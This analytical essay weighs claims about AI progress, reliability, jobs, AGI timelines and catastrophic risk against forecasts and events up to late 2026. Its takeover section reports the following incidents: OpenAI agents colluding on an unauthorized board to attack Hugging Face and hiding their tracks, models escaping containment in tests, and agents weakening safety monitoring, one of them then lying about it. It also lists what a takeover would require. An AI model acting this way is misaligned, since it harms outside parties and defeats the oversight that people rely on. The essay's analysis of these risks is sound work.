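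The sudden change may partly be a recovery. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. If that's right, anyone who said in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled was nearly right, and the 2026 rate of progress may not last.

*n+1* was wrong to predict that AI's abilities would stall, because those abilities also depend on the second stage of training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for answers that work. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, o3, had nearly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the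 frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It can therefore fail to reflect a large part of what a finished model can do.

Pretraining loss may also make progress look too sudden. OpenAI's perplexity, which is calculated from this loss, breaks from its trend in 2026, but two broad indexes of ability don't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. METR suggested that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, but called this a hypothesis.

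The evidence for an earlier acceleration is clearer, though it doesn't appear on every test. Epoch AI found that AI abilities began to improve faster around the time companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. But progress on a fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, continued at its old rate. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether AI is improving faster than before, but none of these measures supports the claim that it has stopped improving.

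### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Sanders and Casar said in September 2026 that current models can already "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Williams cites a METR assessment that supports their claim. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate, and METR thought AI was probably causing most of the current acceleration.

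*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's long-running thread, questions this explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic did so later. If AI had caused a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

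This is a good objection to inferring the cause from the trend. But it doesn't show that AI contributes little, because two companies can speed up by a similar amount for different reasons. A better test would be to give some research teams the latest models and others only older ones, then compare how much they accomplish. Even then, people would have to decide how large an effect counts as "greatly".

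The same history supports one of Sacks's claims from August 2025, that AI companies kept overtaking one another. OpenAI dominated for a while after it accelerated, and then Anthropic caught up.

### How reliable is it?

Left critics often say that chatbots make things up, and Doctorow warned in December 2025 about errors in code that a tired reviewer would miss. Sacks agrees with Doctorow on little else, but he wrote in summer 2025 that a model's output "must be verified" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). Both were right, and their warnings still apply to most uses.

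Even the impressive figures on task length allow for many mistakes. METR reports the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. That is fine for comparing models, but a 50% failure rate would be unacceptable in work such as preparing tax returns.

Small error rates also add up when a task has many steps. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. It will get five in a row right with probability

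0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

If a system completes each step correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time. In real work, however, errors can often be corrected. For example, a system that runs the program it wrote can detect a crash and fix the mistake.

Other mistakes are harder to catch. Kumar and colleagues accept that chatbots have invented legal cases, scientific papers and books. They say the problem was worse in earlier models, which couldn't search the web, but that developers may never fully solve it, which matters most where safety is at stake.

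AI can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and also invent a court case. The difference is that a computer can check a proof. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or about 9%, which is very useful if a checker can throw out the failures. People still had to do some of the sorting, because only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete computer-checked proof. Within days the company had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a precedent may get a convincing answer and no warning that the case doesn't exist.

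Kumar and colleagues argue that the fair question is whether a person would make more mistakes without the chatbot. Someone with a medical question who can't see a doctor may well be better off asking the chatbot. For a lawyer who needs a precedent, the comparison is less favorable to the chatbot, because legal databases list the real cases.

### What the companies claimed too early

AI companies have also described abilities before AI had them. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. When that time was up, Zvi estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code in finished products. He thought Amodei had mainly misjudged how quickly people adopt new tools, and concluded that readers should give Anthropic's forecasts less weight. A reader replied that Amodei never made clear whether he meant code at Anthropic or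 everywhere, which would make the prediction vague rather than wrong.

Later that year, Amodei told the journalist Anderson Cooper that AI was "starting to get better than humans at almost all intellectual tasks", Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*. At the time, AI's most celebrated achievement in mathematics was matching the best high school students at an international competition. Sixteen months later, it was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. For mathematics, Amodei's claim therefore looks much more accurate as a forecast than as a description of what AI could do when he made it.

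Both sides were wrong about the timing of AI progress. Amodei described AI as if the next year's progress had already happened, while *n+1* described the next year as if there would be none. But a person who planned around *n+1*'s description would have been more wrong about what AI could do by the end of 2026.

### Has AI taken jobs?

Opinions about AI's effect on jobs cut across the usual coalitions. Bender and Hanna wrote in 2025 that AI "is not going to replace your job", and Sacks wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself", but Hawley and Amodei both warned of serious harm to workers. Even the *n+1* editorial that predicted a stall opened with the claim that AI was threatening copywriters, translators and illustrators with mass unemployment (RealClearBooks, *Large Language Muddle*, 2025).

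The clearest losses of work are in particular trades. Kumar and colleagues report that freelance writers are losing work, that publishers are passing over illustrators for image generators, and that newsrooms need fewer journalists, copyeditors and translators. But they wrote in 2026 that nobody yet knew whether automation was disrupting the economy on a large scale. These trades employ a small share of all workers, so they could shrink a lot without changing national employment much.

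According to Newport, Amodei said in 2025 that AI might wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. The five years run until 2030, so it is too early to call him wrong.

National job totals alone can't settle the question. Higher interest rates can also slow hiring, and any count of "missing" jobs depends on what would have happened without AI. If a country has 50 million office jobs and that number has been growing by 1% a year, six more years at that rate would add about 3.1 million. If growth would have slowed to 0.5% a year even without AI, perhaps because fewer young people were entering the workforce, the country would add only 1.5 million. A comparison with the old trend would then show about 1.6 million missing jobs, even if AI had eliminated none.

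Researchers could separate AI's effect from these other causes by comparing employers in the same industry that adopted AI at different times. If AI is the cause, hiring should have slowed first at the early adopters and most in the kinds of work AI does best.

Bender and Hanna's sentence could also be literally true while leaving out a harm. If companies used AI to avoid hiring, graduates might not find jobs even though everyone already employed kept theirs. Whether the record supports Hawley's complaint depends on whom he means by "the working man". Kumar and colleagues describe losses among writers, artists and translators, which don't show that AI has hurt people in factories or warehouses.

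### What a crash would and wouldn't show

*n+1* predicted that "the AI bubble" would burst, and Doctorow has also called the boom a bubble. Neither said when it would end, so they may still be right even though no crash has come. But a fall in share prices would be poor evidence that AI doesn't work.

A share price depends on how fast investors expect profits to grow, as in Doctorow's example of Amazon and Target. In a standard formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which they expect profits to grow. Take a company with a profit of $10 billion whose investors require a return of 10%. If they expect growth of 8% a year, it is worth

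$10 billion / (0.10 − 0.08) = $500 billion.

If they lower their forecast to 5%, the company loses 60% of its value and is worth $200 billion, even though its products work as well as they did the day before.

Investors in a useful technology can also lose money because its customers get most of the benefit. If several companies sell equally good models, competition pushes prices down until there is little profit left. American technology shares lost more than three quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, while internet use grew every year.

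OpenAI's finances show how a product that many people find useful can still be a bad investment. By February 2026, the company reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT (The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*). According to Karpf, Sam Altman told journalists at a dinner in August 2025 that OpenAI would be profitable if not for the cost of training its models. So customers may be paying more than it costs to serve them, but OpenAI can't stop training new models without falling behind its competitors.

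Doctorow goes further and predicts that after the crash the "janky AI" will be gone and employers won't be able to rehire the workers they fired. This is unlikely. A trained model is a file that costs far less to run than it did to train. If its owner went bankrupt, creditors could sell the model to another company, and anyone who had downloaded an open model could keep using it.

A crash could still slow progress, because companies would have less money for chips and training. *n+1*'s stall might then happen for financial rather than technical reasons. Rising prices are equally poor evidence that AI is capable. Investors have valued cryptocurrencies at more than a trillion dollars despite doubts about whether they help to produce anything.

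## Do the claims about superintelligence and loss of control match the record?

Claims about where AI is heading are harder to check than claims about what it can already do. Events have contradicted the broadest version of Donald Trump's statement that the danger is a hoax. They haven't settled whether superintelligence is near, whether catastrophe is likely, or whether slowing down would give China the lead.

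### Is superintelligence near?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his forecast twice in 2026. In April he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years. By October he was saying two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. Between June and October, the middle of his range moved 14 months earlier, from mid-2030 to spring 2029.

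Digg reported that in late November Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Both men were forecasting AI as capable as people, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence.

People who work at AI companies expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. On average, staff expected that AI could do 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed American adults expected 28%.

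The staff and the public had similar views of what AI could already do. They may disagree about the future because they have had different experiences with AI. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters.

Anthropic's staff see new models before the public does, but many probably also have a financial stake in rapid progress, since the company is now public and worth $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

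Outside experts give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about

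0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40,

and the chance by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person. But even on this panel, the typical expert evidently saw a substantial chance of AGI within 13 years.

### Why the dates don't compare

The forecasters are predicting different things. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on how to score such forecasts, compares the panel with two other groups. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report* but doesn't define AGI, so the prediction seems hard to grade. He graded his ten predictions from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

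The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder" instead.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Shane Legg | AI can do the mental tasks that a typical person can | 65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI can replace the people who write code at an AI laboratory | 2028 |
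| Demis Hassabis | AI has all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Anthropic staff | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| Median expert on the panel | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

The panel's definition is especially demanding. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A system that outperformed every lawyer and engineer but fell short in literary translation would not qualify, nor would one that could do everything but was kept secret.

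Suppose AI reaches this level in half of occupations in 2028 and in another 5% each year after that. Someone who defines AGI by the typical occupation would correctly date it to 2028, and someone who requires every occupation would correctly date it to 2038. Their dates would differ by ten years even if they made the same predictions about what AI will do.

Hassabis's definition sounds broad too, so wording can't explain all of the gap between him and the panel. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he has proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can work out general relativity. A system could pass that test and still be poor at other work, such as accounting.

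### Whose forecasts have done better?

Elon Musk made the boldest forecast. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI "might" be smarter than any individual person by the end of the year, and would be "no later than next year", according to a World Economic Forum transcript.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, this hasn't happened. AI has proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but people still set the research agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that AI still makes things up and can't write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Musk did say "might", so he can claim he wasn't strictly wrong. His firmer date, the end of 2027, has not yet passed.

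Elon Musk's record is a reason to doubt his latest AI forecast. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his April 2024 forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he said AI could outperform people in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028. The predicted date was 20 months away in 2024 and 15 to 27 months away in 2026, so it has hardly come any closer. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply.

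But Musk isn't typical. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders only a little faster. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as 6 to 18 months. If the same correction applied to longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035, which is still well before 2050.

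Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so this conclusion suits him, although he counts himself among the people who were too slow. A correction that works for six-month forecasts may fail for longer ones, because the last few abilities could be the hardest to achieve.

The panel's own forecasts support Todd on short-term progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year over 15 years. By late November 2026, Williams could point to two such solutions.

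Something similar happened with software tasks. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts forecast that the longest task AI could complete with 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. If the length kept doubling every 3.5 months, as METR's figures for 50% success implied early in the year, it would reach eight hours around October 2026.

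These misses show that the experts underestimated AI in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answers, but they may not be as wrong about other occupations. Still, a panel that answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of the fall would probably give earlier dates now.

Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 should become less confident if, at the end of 2027, AI still can't run a month-long research project without a person choosing the questions. If AI laboratories keep speeding up while their staff do less and less of the research, people who expect it after 2050 should reconsider. Outsiders may have trouble telling whether either has happened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

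### Williams's limited skepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams defends a position between Musk's and that of people who dismiss the whole subject. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" that combines three predictions:

1. Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task.
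3. Those systems will transform the world soon afterward, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade.

Each prediction is about the direction of AI progress as well as its speed and scale. Williams thinks good skeptical arguments count only against the speed and scale. The superintelligence perspective could still be right about the direction even if AI improves itself slowly, becomes superhuman at only some things, and takes decades to change the economy, as electricity did.

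One of Williams's general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so someone who predicts the fastest transformation in human history, starting within a few years, needs very strong evidence. This is a sensible starting point, but it has misled careful people before. Williams points to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters all but ruled out the gold medal in mathematics that AI won in 2025. Kokotajlo, whom many people would have called extreme, wrote a scenario in 2021 for AI up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well.

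The superintelligence perspective deserves only modest credit for getting the direction right, though, since most people already expect AI to keep improving. It is distinctive mainly because it predicts superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is three years away, governments have to act before they understand the problem, but if it is thirty years away, they can test several kinds of regulation and negotiate a treaty.

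Williams's stronger point is that no skeptical argument he knows of is decisive. A reasonable skeptic must therefore admit that the superintelligence perspective might be right, and Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

The experts on the institute's panel seem to hold a similar mix of views. They put the chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be comparable to electricity's at 35%, to agriculture's at 24%, and to that of the rise of humans at 11%. So they thought AI was as likely to exceed electricity's impact as to match it.

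### Is the danger a hoax or a marketing stunt?

People who dismiss the danger make different claims. Trump has said the warnings are false. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders increase their power by presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks AI companies are trying to build something they can't.

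O'Sullivan could be right about who benefits even if the danger is real. It is more useful to look at what AI agents have done and how people outside the companies interpret it.

The best evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated it for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) explains that the agents achieved things together that none could have done alone.

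The investigating team was small and spent only six days at OpenAI. Both groups exist to study the dangers of AI, so they aren't neutral about whether those dangers matter. But neither group sells AI, and their report embarrassed OpenAI.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own models had escaped containment and reached outside networks during tests, according to Phillips. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. In two later cases described by ABC News, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. These two cases did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but they may be more worrying because people rely on monitoring to find out that something has gone wrong.

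A list of cases doesn't show how often agents fail, since OpenAI's agents may have completed millions of tasks without trouble. But even a very low failure rate would matter as companies use more agents. If one task in a million goes seriously wrong and companies run ten million tasks a day, ten will go seriously wrong every day.

These incidents are enough to reject the claim that the danger is entirely a hoax. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, which would require several things that the July attack didn't involve.

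| What an AI takeover would probably require | Did it happen in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Agents act against explicit instructions | Yes |
| Agents cooperate without permission | Yes |
| Agents avoid detection for days | Yes, and they tried to cover their tracks |
| Agents keep running when people try to shut them down | No sign of it |
| Agents pursue a goal that puts them in lasting conflict with people | No sign of it. They seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored |
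| Agents have the means to kill on a large scale | No |

The attack was a failure of supervision rather than a full loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop its agents once it noticed them. The agents' apparent motive was to do well on a test. It is reassuring that they weren't seeking power, but disturbing that such an ordinary goal led them to attack another company.

People with no stake in AI companies disagree about how much these risks matter. Besides the governor of the Bank of England, Phillips cites dozens of researchers with no financial interest who have called for stronger precautions. Kumar and colleagues reject many of the left's arguments against AI but take the risks of mass death and even extinction seriously. However, 57.5% of the experts on the institute's panel expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with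 42% of the public. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still support precautions against the worst outcomes.

The day after Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill billions of people, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. This is a better argument than the claim that everyone is lying. If Newport is right, the employees can be completely sincere and still be wrong.

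But not knowing how to build something is weaker evidence in AI than in most kinds of engineering. Nobody can build a bridge without a design, whereas AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. Nobody wrote down in advance how a program could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Newport's argument would be stronger if he could name an ability that superintelligence requires and training can't produce.

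If independent investigators find an AI system that keeps operating after its owner has tried to shut it down, people who think the danger is a hoax should change their minds. People who think the danger is grave should worry less if companies use many times more AI agents for several years and outside auditors with full access find fewer serious violations each year.

### Is catastrophe likely?

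When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI, including his colleagues, "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out.

There is good evidence that some of them do. According to Phillips, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. But nobody knows how common this view is among the thousands of people who work at AI companies. Sacher and colleagues reported Anthropic staff's expectations about discoveries, work and unemployment, but not about extinction. Their results support only the part of Coxon's claim that says most of his former colleagues expect very capable AI soon.

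The word "could" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both say that AI could kill everyone.

Anthropic's staff are also an unusual group. Nolan describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. People with that fear had a reason to join, so agreement among the staff is weaker evidence than it would be among people who had joined for other reasons. Their fear does go somewhat against their financial interest, because a government that shared it might restrict the company's products.

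Other groups give lower numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Williams cites, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so their low figure deserves less weight than it did in 2022, though misjudging how fast AI improves doesn't mean they misjudged the risk of extinction.

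These estimates vary so much because there are no past cases to count. Forecasters have to guess at several steps and multiply. Suppose one person sees a 60% chance of superintelligence within the decade, a 40% chance that it would have goals people can't correct, and a 50% chance that people would then fail to recover. Her estimate is

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12.

A skeptic who answers 20%, 10% and 10% gets 0.2%. Their guesses about the individual steps differ by a factor of three to five, and these differences multiply, so their conclusions differ by a factor of 60. Neither can show that the other has made a mistake, because each number is a judgment.

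Waiting won't settle the matter either. Suppose somebody thinks that an estimate of 10% per decade and an estimate of 1% are equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the chance that the higher estimate was right should fall only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

Ten safe years would be almost no evidence against Hubinger's figure.

The claim that "catastrophe is likely" also goes further than Hubinger did, since a 10% chance means that catastrophe probably won't happen. It would still be an extraordinary risk, about 1% a year, and few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

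Evidence about the individual steps would be more informative than waiting for the outcome. In one useful experiment, one team would train dangerous habits into some models but not others, and a second team would try to identify the dangerous ones. If the second team succeeded almost every time, even with the most capable models, people who fear catastrophe should lower their estimates of the risk, because developers could catch a dangerous system before releasing it. Skeptics should raise their estimates if a model behaved well throughout its safety tests but pursued a harmful goal once in use, particularly if it had recognized that it was being tested.

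### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The answer depends on how far ahead the United States is, how long it slows down and what China does in the meantime. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. At Davos, Musk guessed that open models might be a year behind closed ones. The true gap is uncertain because companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased models.

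A gap of a few months can be large when AI is improving this fast. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.5 months in both countries, a six-month lead means that American systems can handle tasks

2^(6/3.5) ≈ 3.3

times as long. A three-month American pause would reduce that advantage to about 1.8 times. So a short pause would have a real cost without giving up the lead, whereas a pause of a year would put China ahead if it carried on at full speed.

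Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China, and by late November 2026 it had also stopped shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its restrictions, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports. But Bloomberg reported that advanced Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China had turned up in at least two Chinese data centers.

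China has an advantage in electricity, which Musk considers the main limit on the use of AI. China's energy regulator reported about 278 gigawatts of new solar power in 2024. Musk greatly exaggerated the pace at the World Economic Forum, where he said China installs more than 1,000 gigawatts a year, enough for about 250 gigawatts of steady supply, or half of average American consumption. By his rule of thumb, the solar power added in 2024 gives about 70 gigawatts of steady supply, or roughly 14% of average American consumption. If power becomes scarcer than chips, China will find it easier to catch up.

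China's policy leaves open whether it would agree to slow down. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public AI services that could influence opinion. These rules are mostly about political content, but they show that China is willing to delay AI products for reasons it considers important. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. A month later, the government published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. Given these priorities, China might well sign an agreement on the most dangerous systems while continuing to build everything else as fast as it could.

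Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that the Trump administration treats American leadership in AI as a requirement of national security, which lets it oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

Someone who opposes a slowdown because of competition with China should reconsider if China let foreign inspectors check its largest data centers. They should also reconsider if Chinese progress slowed whenever American companies stopped releasing new models, because that would suggest that Chinese developers depend on copying American advances and that the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing. Someone who favors a slowdown should reconsider if American companies held back for a few months and a Chinese company used the time to overtake them.
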